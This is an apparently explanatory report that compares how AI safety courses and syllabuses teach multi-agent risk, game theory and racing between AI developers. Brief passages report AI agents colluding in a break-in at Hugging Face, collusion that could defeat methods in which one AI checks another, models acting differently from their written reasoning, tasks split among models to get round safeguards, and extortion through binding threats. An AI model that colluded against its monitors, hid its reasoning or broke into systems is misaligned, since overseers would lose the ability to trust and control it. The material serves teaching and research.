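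To study norms, participants return to the prisoner's dilemma, but the two prisoners now belong to a criminal community that despises informers. Participants have to explain why selfish prisoners would stay silent, then write a payoff table that fits. If the community's revenge on anyone who confesses is as bad as six more years in prison, Hendrycks's game between Alice and Bob has these payoffs, with Alice's years first and lower numbers better.

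| | Bob keeps silent | Bob confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice keeps silent** | 1, 1 | 8, 6 |
| **Alice confesses** | 6, 8 | 9, 9 |

Silence is now better for Alice whatever Bob does, because 1 is less than 6 and 8 is less than 9. The prisoners must believe that someone will take revenge, but they don't need to care about each other or expect to meet again. Revenge is risky for whoever takes it, so the community also has a collective action problem. The exercise also shows that a norm can help a community's members at the expense of others, in this case the police.

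Punishment and reputation work among AI agents only if the agents can recognise each other. The course includes a proposal for agent identification, in which a government might issue IDs and agents might refuse to deal with any agent that lacks one or has a bad record. The Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* (September 2026) gives a further reason for working on rules instead of motives. In an open market, nobody can guarantee that every agent has received the same moral instruction, or that an instruction to sacrifice its own payoff will survive stronger pressure to perform. Tougher agents are also harder to police, so the rules will face the same pressure.

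### AI as a help to human cooperation

Section 6 of the Cooperative AI Foundation's course, *AI for Human Cooperation*, moves from cooperation among AI systems to cooperation among people. Participants read about the AI Economist, a system in which one program learns to set taxes while simulated workers learn how to respond. The tax-setting program acts as a mechanism designer, but people must first decide what the taxes are meant to achieve.

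Two other projects address that earlier problem. Pol.is, which Taiwan has used to gather views on proposed laws, maps the opinions of large groups and doesn't let people reply to one another. Course participants discuss why, and one plausible reason is that replies turn a survey of opinion into an argument between the loudest people. The Habermas machine, from Google DeepMind, drafts statements that a divided group might accept, with the aim of winning wide agreement and reducing division.

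*AI Tools for Existential Security*, one of the readings, points out that coordination tools, which help groups agree, can also help them do more harm. A cartel or a group planning a coup would benefit from such tools, for example. Participants have to say what the harm might be and how to guard against it.

### How cooperation can backfire

Both editions of the course cover the dual-use side of cooperative skills, which can be used for harm as well as good. The earlier edition did so under BlueDot Impact's title *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI*, and the current one does so in section 7, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Back-fire Risks*. An optional essay in the earlier edition, *Cooperative AI*, describes how its author came to the field's list of skills straight from BlueDot's AI safety course and reacted to their dual-use side. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* had already included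 exclusion and coercion among the possible harms of these skills.

Commitment is the clearest case, because the technology that makes promises believable also makes extortion believable. If one developer could bind itself to be careful whenever its rival was careful and to race otherwise, the rival would get 3 points for being careful and 2 for racing, which would resolve the dilemma. But suppose an agent demands 2 points from another and threatens to destroy 3 of the other's points if it refuses, losing 1 of its own in the process. If the agent can't bind itself, the threat is weak, because the agent would only lose a point by carrying it out. Once it can prove that it is bound to act, the victim does better to hand over the 2 points.

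It can also start a commitment race, in which each side hurries to bind itself before it knows what the other will do. If Ben can lock himself into Stravinsky and prove it, Ana's best reply is to join him and get 1 point. She has the same reason to lock herself into Bach first. If both do so at once, they go to separate concerts and neither can back down. Waiting to learn more would help them avoid this, but whoever waits may lose the advantage.

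Theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want, can likewise help or harm people. An AI system needs much the same understanding of someone to avoid a needless conflict as it does to cheat them. In Hendrycks's lawsuit, the customer would accept any settlement above $14,000 and the shop owner would pay up to $34,000. A system that worked out the customer's limit could prevent a trial by offering slightly more than $14,000, but the owner would then keep nearly all of the $20,000 that the settlement saves. If the system also persuaded the customer that her chance of winning was 30 per cent instead of 60, she would accept anything above $2,000.

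The Foundation's last main example is punishment. Norms collapse if nobody will punish those who break them, but an agent that is good at punishing is also good at coercion. The Foundation describes punitiveness as a tendency that can support cooperation or conflict, depending on the context. It also awarded Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, 639,830 Swedish kronor to find ways of measuring AI systems' coercive abilities.

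The Foundation concludes that an AI system with the wrong goals would be much more dangerous if it were skilled at influencing others, so researchers should be very careful about improving such skills before they know how to align systems. It recommends differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, but says it is not yet clear what this would mean for cooperative AI. In the section's longest task, participants spend 45 minutes looking back through the course's readings for research that might do harm.

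Researchers may find few safe choices. Even a tool that seems purely beneficial, such as one that lets an agent prove it has kept a promise, can help an extortionist prove that a threat is binding. The advice to be cautious is also hard to follow in a field that aims to improve cooperative skills, and the Foundation leaves much of the judgement to individual researchers and the colleagues they consult.

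Cooperation can also be harmful, in which case it is usually called collusion, but the Foundation notes that no clear technical line separates the two. To a researcher measuring cooperation, the prisoners' silence in the norm exercise would look the same as two companies keeping a safety agreement. The difference is who is worse off as a result, so a researcher who records only whether agents cooperate can't tell a good result from a bad one.

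### The balance of the course

Most of the Foundation's course is about remedies. Cooperative agents, infrastructure and AI for human cooperation take up 12 and a half of the 27 hours, or 46 per cent, and back-fire risks take up another 12 per cent. In Hendrycks's chapter, game theory fills 40 per cent of the pages and cooperation about a sixth. The contrast is less sharp than these figures suggest, because participants in the Foundation's course use game theory in nearly every section, although its basics are covered only in an optional appendix.

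The larger difference is in who the players are. The Center for AI Safety says the textbook's chapter covers competitive pressures in AI development, obstacles to governance and the challenges of building cooperative AI systems. The Foundation's whole course is about the last of these. No section is about the race between developers, and companies appear mostly as the owners or makers of agents. Participants therefore study why a firm might refuse to sell a fair-minded agent, but have little material on why a government might refuse to sign a treaty.

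In return, students meet a player who is rare in models of the race. The two firms or states in those models know their payoffs and work out a reply, whereas Ana doesn't know hers and Ben profits by controlling what she finds out. Her position is closer to that of an AI system that is still learning. For such a player, the textbook's advice to change the payoffs is incomplete, because a learner responds only to the payoffs it has experienced.

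The course's emphasis fits its purpose, which is partly to recruit researchers. The final section, *Prioritisation*, takes four hours and 15 minutes. Participants hear a talk by Lewis Hammond on choosing research that matters, draft their own research agenda and read about fellowships and grants. They also spend an hour on the Foundation's list of funding priorities, choosing one more area that they would rank highly if the Foundation had more money.

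## Which account of multi-agent risk do the courses share?

Participants in the Cooperative AI Foundation's course return several times to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025). BlueDot Impact has also assigned the report, and the Center for AI Safety added it to the online reading list for the textbook's chapter on collective action problems. The report describes three ways in which a group of AI agents can fail and seven conditions that make failure more likely. It leaves out dangers that a single system could cause in much the same way, such as pursuing the wrong goal.

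The three organisations didn't choose the report entirely independently. The Foundation published both the report and the course, and BlueDot hosted the course's earlier edition. The report's 44 authors come from universities and companies such as Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but Hammond and colleagues note that not every author necessarily agrees with every claim.

### How much of the report participants read

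The Cooperative AI Foundation's participants read more of the report than those on the other courses. In the section on large and complex systems, they spend an hour and 20 minutes on extracts. The Foundation expects them to be able to describe four of the seven conditions afterwards: network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics and emergent agency. The final section requires 45 minutes on the report's chapter about AI safety, governance and ethics. Participants then spend half an hour choosing two or three of its research directions and deciding which matters most. The two readings take two hours and five minutes, and participants also read other parts of the report during the course.

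BlueDot Impact's participants have less time. In January 2026, the report was the last of six required readings in *The technical challenge with AI*, the first unit of its Technical AI Safety course. The course allotted an hour and 50 minutes for all six, an average of about 18 minutes each. The unit was still in BlueDot's course outline in May, but the outline doesn't list its readings. In the earlier edition of the Foundation's course, the first core session, *Cooperative AI*, had five required readings in an hour and 40 minutes, an average of 20 minutes each.

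The report's main text is 48 pages long. In 20 minutes, a participant can read the summary and learn the names of the categories, but can't study much of the evidence for them.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by whether the agents' aims agree and whether people want the agents to cooperate.

| | People want cooperation | People don't want cooperation |
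|---|---|---|
| **The agents have the same aim** | Miscoordination | Collusion |
| **Their aims partly agree and partly conflict** | Conflict | Collusion |

Miscoordination happens when agents with the same aim fail to fit their actions together. For example, two self-driving cars that meet on an unmarked road both want to avoid a crash. They will pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, but not if they follow different rules. Agents have the same aim if they rank every outcome the same way, and identical instructions don't guarantee this. Two sales agents that are each told to win the same customer have opposing aims.

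Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" more broadly than most people do, to mean any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that could be better for one agent without being worse for another. Economists call the set of outcomes that can't be improved in this way the Pareto frontier. Two developers who both race get 2 points each when both could have had 3, so they are in conflict even if neither attacks the other.

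By this definition, some harmful outcomes aren't conflict. If one developer races while its rival is careful, the payoffs are 4 and 1, and no other outcome in the table raises one payoff without lowering the other. Extortion isn't conflict either when the victim pays, since the victim loses exactly what the extortionist gains. Hammond and colleagues still list extortion as a form of conflict, which fits their definition only if making the threat uses up resources or somebody carries it out. A researcher who measured only conflict in this sense could overlook strong agents that routinely take advantage of weak ones. The report covers that danger separately as "agentic inequality", in which people with better agents, or more of them, out-negotiate everyone else.

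Collusion is cooperation that people don't want. From 2017, many German petrol stations adopted software that adjusted prices using data on competitors, the weather and past sales. Margins rose by 28 per cent in markets with two stations, and by 9 per cent across all markets with more than one. The larger rise in two-station markets is consistent with collusion, because two sellers can monitor each other more easily than ten can. Software can collude without being programmed to, because it can learn from experience that cutting its price leads its rival to cut prices too.

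Two petrol stations could have the same prisoner's dilemma payoffs as the two developers, with a high price in place of care and undercutting in place of racing. The stations do best together when both keep prices high, but drivers do best when both undercut. So people want the developers to cooperate but the stations to undercut each other.

Collusion between AI systems could also undermine several proposed safety methods in which one system checks another. Hammond and colleagues found very few studies of how well such methods resist collusion.

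The distinction between the three failures matters most for choosing a remedy. Agents with the same aim have no reason to lie, so one can announce its plan and the others can follow. In a conflict, the announcement may be a bluff. Among colluding agents, better communication makes the problem worse. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems improve, but think conflict and collusion could get worse.

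### Seven conditions that make failure more likely

Hammond and colleagues call these conditions risk factors. Most can contribute to any of the three failures.

| Risk factor | How it causes trouble | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others need to know | A buyer can't trust the seller of a used car, so a good car goes unsold |
| Network effects | A small change spreads through a whole group | One faulty update to a model cuts off thousands of agents that rely on it |
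| Selection pressures | Training and users' choices favour some traits over others | Agents that train against fierce rivals become more aggressive |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another set off feedback loops | Two pricing programs raise the price of a textbook to $24 million |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, or can make believable threats | A Soviet system could launch nuclear missiles if the country's leaders could no longer act |
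| Emergent agency | A group has goals or abilities that no member has | Termites build a mound that no single termite could build |
| Multi-agent security | Many agents give attackers new methods and new targets | An attacker divides a forbidden task among several models |

The textbook sale took place on Amazon in 2011. Two simple rules could produce such a price. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one seller's program always charges 1 per cent less than its rival, and the other's charges 25 per cent more because its seller has a better reputation. Each round multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.25, or 1.2375, so a $50 book passes $24 million in round 62. If the second program added only 1 per cent, the multiplier would be 0.9999 and the price would slowly fall. An inspector who examined only one program couldn't predict either result, because each depends on both multipliers.

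Several factors can also contribute to the same conflict one after another. Hammond and colleagues describe one that begins because one side lacks information, escalates through a feedback loop and lasts because neither side trusts the other to keep a promise. They don't claim that their list of factors is complete or that the categories never overlap.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of safety tests, already cites the seven factors and treats multi-agent risk as a separate category. But its own list of multi-agent failures has only one entry for agents that fail to cooperate, "coordination failures", in which they work at cross-purposes. This entry doesn't distinguish miscoordination from conflict, so a developer who used the list might try to fix a bargaining problem by giving the agents a better way to talk.

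### Driving, fishing and rewriting the news

The report has 13 case studies. Three are historical events, seven are results from other researchers and three are new experiments. The historical events involved pricing software, trading algorithms and automated weapons, not language models.

In one of the new experiments, Hammond and colleagues trained two copies of the language model GPT-3.5 on different driving rules. One learned the American rule of moving right to let an ambulance pass, and the other learned to move left, as in India. A third model described a simulated two-lane road with an ambulance approaching from behind, and each driver chose a move without consulting the other. The drivers blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 runs, compared with two of 40 for copies without this training.

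This result follows largely from the design. If both drivers had always obeyed their training, they would have blocked the ambulance every time, so the experiment mainly measured how well the training had worked. It still clearly shows that two systems can each follow their own rules correctly and fail together. It is weak evidence about real cars, because it left out the sensors and continuous steering they rely on. The copies without special training did better because they shared the same habits, although such similarity makes a group of trading agents more fragile.

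The second example is GovSim, a benchmark in which Piatti and colleagues tested 15 language models on sharing a fishery, a pasture and a limit on pollution. The best models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 per cent of runs.

This can happen easily. Suppose five crews share a lake with 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever they leave doubles each month, up to 100 tonnes. If each crew takes 10 tonnes a month, 50 remain and the lake refills. If each takes 12, the 40 that remain grow to only 80. The next month's catch leaves 20, which grow to 40, and the crews take all of those in the third month. Each crew has then caught 32 tonnes in total, whereas taking 10 a month would have given it 40 after four months.

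The crews in this example would all be better off if they all held back, so a collapse could mean that the agents were selfish or that they hadn't worked out the consequences. The 54 per cent figure doesn't show which. Better reasoning would fix the second problem but not necessarily the first, because a selfish crew could still gain by taking extra while the others held back. Piatti and colleagues published their results in 2024, so the figure is also a poor guide to newer models.

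In the third example, Hammond and colleagues tested whether facts survive repeated rewriting. They had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each of 100 BuzzFeed news articles. GPT-3.5 then rewrote each article repeatedly in different styles, such as one for teenagers. After each rewrite, a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 answered the questions from the new version, and GPT-4 marked the answers. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite.

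Losing about 6 per cent of the remaining correct answers at each rewrite would produce this fall. A test of a single rewrite would have shown about 90 per cent of answers correct and might not have raised concern. However, a wrong answer could mean that a rewrite had left out a detail, not that it had stated something false. One system rewriting its own work eight times would probably lose facts in the same way, so the example barely fits this report, which covers only dangers that need several agents. Giving every rewriter the original article would prevent much of the loss.

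### What the Hugging Face break-in adds

All three experiments took place in simulations or on test material, and Hammond and colleagues accept that most of the risks in the report had not yet appeared in practice. In early 2025, they knew of no group of advanced AI agents that had acted as a single agent in an obviously dangerous way. The Hugging Face break-in may be such a case. It fits the report's definition of collusion, since the agents cooperated in a way that nobody at OpenAI wanted and that harmed another company. The break-in therefore gives collusion among language-model agents stronger support than the report's own examples give miscoordination or conflict.

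The break-in is less clearly a case of emergent agency. Hammond and colleagues use the term only for behaviour that the parts don't show on their own, so it wouldn't apply if each agent would have tried to break in alone. Investigators could check by running the same agents one at a time in a secure copy of the test and comparing what they did.

### Why companies may do too little

In the chapter that the Foundation assigns last, Hammond and colleagues argue that companies won't do enough about multi-agent risks on their own, because many of these risks are collective action problems. Companies have a reason to build common ways for agents to communicate, since customers will pay for agents that can work with others. They have less reason to build tools for reporting incidents, because much of the benefit goes to rivals and the public. Companies may also need to test their agents together,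 since the agents will meet after release, but each company wants to keep its unreleased systems secret. Hammond and colleagues suggest that governments could help arrange joint tests.

Making companies pay for harm could change their payoffs, as a fine does. But if neither the developer nor the user intended the harm or should have expected it, the law may hold neither of them responsible. When several agents contribute to the harm, a court must also decide how to divide the blame. Joint and several liability would help with this by letting a victim recover the whole loss from any one responsible party, but the court must first find someone responsible.

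### The report beside the textbook

Hendrycks organizes his chapter by theories of why groups fail, while Hammond and colleagues organize their report by types of failure and their causes. The two overlap as follows.

| Part of the textbook's chapter | Closest category in the report |
|---|---|
| Game theory | Conflict |
| Cooperation | Mostly remedies, with some overlap with collusion |
| Conflict | Information asymmetries, and commitment and trust |
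| Evolutionary pressures | Selection pressures |

The word "conflict" can confuse a student who reads both texts. Hendrycks mainly uses it for fights and failed bargains, such as the lawsuit over the fall in the shop, while Hammond and colleagues also use it for two companies quietly racing each other. In the Hammond report's terms, the lawsuit goes to trial partly because of an information asymmetry, and Washington's doubt that Beijing would keep an agreement is a problem of commitment and trust.

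The textbook's section on cooperation partly covers collusion, since Hendrycks warns there that related AI systems might favour each other over people. Miscoordination, network effects, destabilising dynamics and multi-agent security don't clearly fit into any of the chapter's four parts. A student who read only that chapter could explain why two developers race, but would have less help explaining the case of the two pricing programs, whose owners weren't trying to outbid each other.

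Hammond and colleagues describe Hendrycks's 2023 work as largely evolutionary and mostly about competition among firms and states. That is a fair description of *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, but less so of *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, in which the AI systems themselves vary and spread. It also doesn't fit the later textbook, which gives more space to game theory than to evolution.

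The report has little about the race between developers, so it can't replace the readings in BlueDot's introductory course.

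## What do university courses, student programmes and open textbooks include?

A graduate seminar at Princeton and a governance course at Stanford also list the report by Hammond and colleagues, and each devotes a session to multi-agent systems. Several other university courses on AI safety cover the subject in part of one lecture or list no session on it.

Most of the courses below are at well-known North American universities, and teachers who publish their syllabuses may differ from those who don't. A session listed on a syllabus is fairly good evidence that students were taught the subject. The lack of a session is weaker evidence that they weren't, because session titles rarely cover everything in a lecture.

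### Harvard's course

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard who also works at OpenAI, taught a new graduate course on AI safety in autumn 2025. *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, by his head teaching assistant, describes it as the university's first. Before it began, Barak asked for advice in the post *Call for suggestions* (2025), which listed an arms race among the ways AI could go wrong. He hoped to learn from nuclear arms control and wanted about 80 per cent of the course to be technical.

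The people who replied recommended work on AI systems that secretly pursue their own goals, how fast AI might improve, law, and methods for inspecting neural networks. Nobody proposed a session on game theory or multi-agent risk. The closest suggestion was one item on a long list from an employee of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems. The item was about preventing AI systems from colluding when developers have them monitor one another.

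The schedule for *CS 2881R* (Barak, 2025) has 13 sessions, and none has game theory, racing between developers or multi-agent risk among its listed topics. The closest is the 20 November session on military and surveillance uses of AI, which included "strategic stability", meaning that no state has a reason to strike first. Hendrycks's table of two rivals who can defend or strike is unstable in this sense, because a rival that strikes while the other defends gets 3 instead of 2. Barak listed no readings for the session, so the schedule doesn't show whether students analysed stability with a table like this, but readers could check the lecture recordings he put online.

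The *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), which Barak wrote for prospective students, does include an arms race. In an appendix, OpenAI's model o3 summarised several published scenarios for the next decade. In o3's figures, economic output grows by 11 per cent over ten years if an arms race leads to war, and by 48 per cent if countries cooperate on safe AI. Barak warns that the numbers are only illustrative. The two scenarios resemble mutual racing and mutual care in the developers' table, but o3 gave no figure for a country that races while the others cooperate, so a student can't tell whether the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

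Two of the 19 projects in Harvard's *Student Final Projects* (2025) studied interaction among AI systems. In one, language models played Mafia, a party game in which a few players hide their identity and lie to the rest. The students concluded that when competition rewards concealment, a model can act differently from the reasoning it writes down. That would weaken any safety method that relies on reading a model's reasoning.

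In the other project, models debated moral questions, which tended to amplify their disagreements. They then played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other player refuses. The students found that models from different companies had different norms of fairness.

For example, suppose two models have 100 points to split. Model X offers 30 and accepts 20 or more, while model Y offers 50 and refuses anything below 40. Two copies of the same model always reach a deal, but when X offers Y 30 points, Y refuses and both get nothing. A company that tested its model only against copies of itself would never see this failure.

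Both projects were experiments that students could run within a term. Barak's preference for technical material may explain why his course had little about governments and companies racing each other, but it doesn't explain the lack of a multi-agent session.

The second edition is now under way. Barak (2026) lists its first six lectures, the last dated 8 October, and none is about multi-agent risk. Racing may have come up in the fourth, on AI systems that improve themselves, because one speaker, Daniel Kokotajlo, is an author of *AI 2027*. That scenario has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which developers slow down.

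### Princeton, Stanford and Toronto

Peter Henderson's spring 2025 seminar at Princeton, *COS 598A* (Henderson, 2025), covered a broader range of multi-agent material. The 26 March meeting, held weeks after the Hammond report came out, was on "Multi-Agent Systems, Simulations, and Alignment". Its reading list has 11 papers, including the report, a simulation in which language models form a society along the lines of Thomas Hobbes's social contract, a game-theoretic treatment of alignment, and an experiment in which AI systems playing against each other learned to use tools.

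All the readings were suggestions. Each week, two panels of students debated one or two papers each, and the rest of the class commented on those papers beforehand and scored them before and after the debate. The panels would have debated at most four of the 11 papers on the list, and they could also propose others. If they had chosen at random from the list, their chance of picking the Hammond report would have been between 18 and 36 per cent. Most students probably looked at something about multi-agent systems, but not necessarily at that report.

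Related papers appear in at least four of the seminar's other meetings. The meeting on attacks includes a paper on malicious instructions that pass between language models, and the one on supervising very capable systems includes a paper on formal contracts between agents. A third includes a study of whether language models escalate military and diplomatic crises. The meeting on concentrated power includes *United States v. RealPage*, an antitrust case about software that recommended rents to competing landlords. The case raises the same worry as the petrol stations' pricing software, but Henderson listed it under regulation, so a student who read only that day's multi-agent list would miss it.

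Stanford's undergraduate safety course, CS120, added multi-agent systems to an existing lecture on attacks. Stanford (2024) scheduled a lecture called "AI Vulnerabilities: Robustness and Adversaries" and no session on multi-agent systems. The following autumn, Stanford (2025) scheduled "Red Teaming, Adversarial Vulnerabilities, and Multi-Agent Systems" for 23 October. Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. A week before that lecture, a guest spoke about social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. That theory helps developers decide whose values a system should follow, but it doesn't describe what happens when several AI systems interact.

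Of these safety courses, *Mathematics for AI Safety* at the University of Toronto (Liokumovich, 2026) spends the most time on game theory. Week 7, which should fall in early November, is on "Game theory of multi-agent interactions". Its three hours of lectures will cover repeated games, bargaining, coordination, commitment, collusion and how agents learn from one another.

The week also includes open-source game theory, the study of players that can read each other's source code before they choose. Suppose each of the two developers hands its decision to a program that is careful if the other program is an exact copy and races otherwise. If both use this program, both are careful and each gets 3. If one developer switches to a program that always races, the other's program races too, and the developer that switched gets 2. Neither gains by switching, so mutual care is an equilibrium even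 though they play only once and there is no fine for racing.

This solution is fragile because a single extra space in one program would make both race, so researchers look for programs that can work out what another program will do instead of comparing the text. Modern AI systems are also neural networks, and even someone with a full copy of one can't reliably predict its behaviour. If these problems were solved, the same method could help two petrol stations keep their prices high.

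Liokumovich's suggested readings also include Hendrycks's textbook, which is free online. A student in Toronto could read its long chapter on collective action problems alongside week 7, but doesn't have to, since the grade depends on a final project. The textbook isn't on Henderson's reading list or the one for Stanford's governance course.

Open textbooks may not spread to universities partly because professors like to design their own courses. In his *Call for suggestions*, Barak wrote that he had never been able to teach from someone else's material and didn't intend to adapt any curriculum wholesale. He is only one teacher, but the large differences among these syllabuses suggest that others work the same way.

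Two further courses show no sign of the subject in their outlines. Barez (2025) lists four topics for *AI Safety and Alignment*, a five-day course at Oxford: alignment, evaluation, interpretability and the social side of alignment. One guest lecturer was Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, who may have discussed competition between states. The objectives in Niekum (2026), for *CS 690S* at the University of Massachusetts, concern making agents' behaviour fit human values and don't mention interaction among agents. These outlines are only weak evidence that the courses leave the subject out, because outlines this short could easily omit a single lecture on multi-agent systems.

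### Courses that start from game theory

Some courses start with multi-agent systems and reach alignment later. The reading list for *CS886*, a graduate course on multi-agent systems taught at the University of Waterloo in winter 2025, begins with two papers on cooperative AI, one of them *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. It then covers game theory, cooperation, social dilemmas, strategic reasoning and mechanism design. Alignment readings begin in March, ten weeks into the term.

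Much of the Waterloo course overlaps with the Cooperative AI Foundation's. Both cover the AI Economist, agents that dislike unequal results, ways of influencing what an opponent learns, and the system that drafts statements a divided group can agree on. Waterloo's students also read the fishing study by Piatti and colleagues and a paper on an AI system that plays Diplomacy at a human level. Diplomacy is a mixed-motive board game in which players negotiate alliances in private and often betray them, so skill at cooperating is hard to separate from skill at deceiving.

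Waterloo's last few reading sessions apply game theory to a different problem, training a single model. In a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and each answer then gets a score that fits their choices. But two out of three people may prefer answer A to B, two out of three B to C, and two out of three C to A. No set of scores can fit these preferences, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

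One of the papers, *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, treats the comparison as a game between two players who each try to choose the answer people prefer. In the example, a player who always chooses A loses to one who chooses C, and every other fixed choice also loses to some answer. The equilibrium is to give each answer a third of the time. This is a use of game theory in alignment, but the two players are a mathematical device, and the method produces only one AI system. A syllabus can therefore mention Nash equilibria without covering multi-agent risk.

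Dartmouth's *MATH 146*, a nine-week course on game theory and AI, ran in autumn 2023. The tentative plan covered evolutionary, repeated and stochastic games, cooperative AI, multi-agent learning and networks in weeks 1 to 7. Week 8 was "Alignment Mechanisms: Serving All Humanity", and students presented projects in week 9.

In a stochastic game, the players' choices affect which game they play next, a feature that the repeated games in Hendrycks's textbook leave out. Suppose that when either developer first races, public trust in AI falls so far that every later payoff in their table is halved. Under the original table, a truce could hold if the chance of another round was at least one half. Now a company that breaks the truce still gains one point at once (4 instead of 3), but afterwards it gets only 1 a round instead of 3, because the payoff for mutual racing has fallen from 2 to 1. This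 larger loss helps deter racing, so the truce can hold if the chance of another round is at least one third.

RAND's model of two states also needs this idea, because the arrival of AGI changes the game by ending it. A student who has taken Dartmouth's course could follow that model easily, but neither the course's weekly titles nor Waterloo's reading list includes a race between AI developers.

### Governance at Stanford

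Racing is easier to find in governance courses. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Persily, Reich and colleagues, 2025) describes 20 lectures for Stanford students of law, computer science, communication and political science. Four of them relate to competition or interaction.

| Lecture | Relevant reading | Place in the course |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Competing visions of the AI transition | *AI 2027*, 71 pages | Required |
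| 8. US law and policy | *America's AI Action Plan: Winning the Race*, 26 pages | Listed without a label |
| 12. National security and geopolitics | *The Real AI Race*, by Kahl and Mitre | Required |
| 17. AI agents and multi-agent dynamics | The Hammond report, 52 pages | Listed without a label |

Lecture 17 covers the risks and governance of decentralised agents that interact. Its five readings total 179 pages for a 90-minute class, or about six hours of reading at two minutes a page. Persily and colleagues expected students to finish the reading before each class, but they graded essays, group work and attendance, so grades did not depend on this particular reading. These students were assigned more of the Hammond report than participants in the Cooperative AI Foundation's course, who spend about two hours on it, but many probably skimmed it.

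The lecture on national security includes an important objection to the race only as supplementary reading. This 2018 article by Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding warns against zero-sum thinking about America and China. A zero-sum game, such as chess, is fully competitive, so no agreement can help both sides. A student who takes the phrase "winning the race" literally may assume that the AI race is zero-sum, unlike the game in the developers' table, and see no point in negotiating.

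*Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposes deterrence by sabotage, is one of 16 readings for the final lecture. The course list doesn't include RAND's reply to it. Law students weren't expected at the last two lectures, which clashed with the Law School's reading period, so they could pass the course without encountering the proposal. None of the 20 lectures has game theory in its title or summary, so students hear a good deal about the race but may lack the tools to work out which game-theoretic model fits it.

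### Student groups and a research organisation's list

MIT AI Alignment, a student group, runs an eight-week introductory reading group called AI Safety Fundamentals, a name BlueDot Impact once used for its own courses. The spring 2026 curriculum covers machine learning, the pace of AI progress, alignment, threat models, methods of control, interpretability, governance and careers. The summer 2026 curriculum covers nearly the same topics, and neither has a week on game theory, racing or multi-agent risk.

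Two of the listed topics are related to competition and racing. One is gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI systems take over their work, partly because competition rewards those who hand over the most. The other is American export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China. These controls are meant to slow a rival in the AI race, but MIT's group covers them alongside liability law in a session on regulation. Participants who treat them as just another regulation may not ask how the rival will respond. The group does all its reading in the weekly meetings, which leaves little time for other topics.

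Brown University's student group runs a policy programme with about an hour of reading and an hour of discussion per session. The titles of the first six sessions in BAIST (2025) range from foundations and machine learning to safety standards, policy tools and controls on computing power. None mentions racing, but an overview of the risks might include it, and the session on computing power would almost certainly discuss rival states. The titles alone therefore don't show whether the programme covers racing.

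Racing has a clearer place in Redwood Research's *AI Futurism Reading List*, which the organisation used for a strategy fellowship. The core of the list has up to eight hours of reading a week for four weeks. The last week covers governance and how companies and powerful states will make decisions about AI. The compiler says they are much less confident about the readings chosen for this week than about the others.

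Fellows study competition between companies through the two endings of *AI 2027*. They study competition between states through about three hours of essays from *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects any arms control agreement on AI to be unstable. The reading list balances these essays with evidence about China. One piece argues that China's 2017 national plan didn't include a goal of building AGI. Another, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023.

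Such evidence is relevant to the assumption that somebody else is already racing, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute. It also suggests how much time a leader could spend on safety. If America's lead is seven months and China doesn't speed up or steal American models, American developers could spend some of that time on testing and stay ahead. The payoff tables can't represent this, because each company or state makes a single choice and none starts ahead. The average lead, though, doesn't show how the gap has changed, and if China's government decided to race, old figures would be a poor guide to its speed.

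Redwood Research's optional readings also include a defence of deterrence by sabotage against its critics and a RAND report on the risk of preventive attacks. Formal strategy appears only in the extended readings, which include chapters from two books by Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining between rivals who also have interests in common. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, he asked people where they would go to meet somebody in New York if they hadn't agreed on a place. Many chose Grand Central Station, because it stood out and they expected the other person to think so too.

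Schelling's idea, now called a focal point, helps with games that have more than one equilibrium. In a stag hunt between two developers, a well-known safety standard may be enough to make caution the obvious choice for both. A prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, so a focal point doesn't help there. A fellow who read only the core list would read the stories about racing without learning this distinction.

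### Do safety courses leave the subject to game theory courses?

A simple count supports the idea that the work is divided. Waterloo's count of seven meetings includes two introductory ones and leaves out a session on voting. The figures for Toronto and Dartmouth are in weeks, not meetings.

| Course | Total sessions or weeks | Mainly about interaction among agents |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard, autumn 2025 | 13 | 0 |
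| Princeton, spring 2025 | 12 | 1 |
| Toronto, autumn 2026 | 12 | 1 |
| Stanford governance, autumn 2025 | 20 | 1 |
| Waterloo, winter 2025 | 12 | 7 |
| Dartmouth, autumn 2023 | 9 | 7 |

There is little sign that safety teachers expect their students to learn game theory elsewhere. Barak's course requires proofs, probability, information theory and the basics of machine learning, but not game theory. Liokumovich's has no formal prerequisites, and the similar courses he recommends are all about AI safety. A Harvard student could finish the safety course without having seen a payoff table, and the syllabus doesn't point to a course that teaches them.

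The Waterloo and Dartmouth courses concentrate on how agents learn to cooperate, and the safety courses concentrate on how one system can go wrong, so a student who took both kinds would still miss the race between companies or states. Among these university courses, students are most likely to study the race in Stanford's governance lectures, which leave out the mathematics. A student who wanted the full argument, from the payoff table to the evidence about real companies and countries, would have to combine courses from three departments.

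The pattern may be changing. CS120 added its multi-agent topic in 2025, and Toronto's course spends a whole week on game theory in 2026. But Harvard's course had reached October of its second year without a session on it. Three courses are too few to establish a trend.

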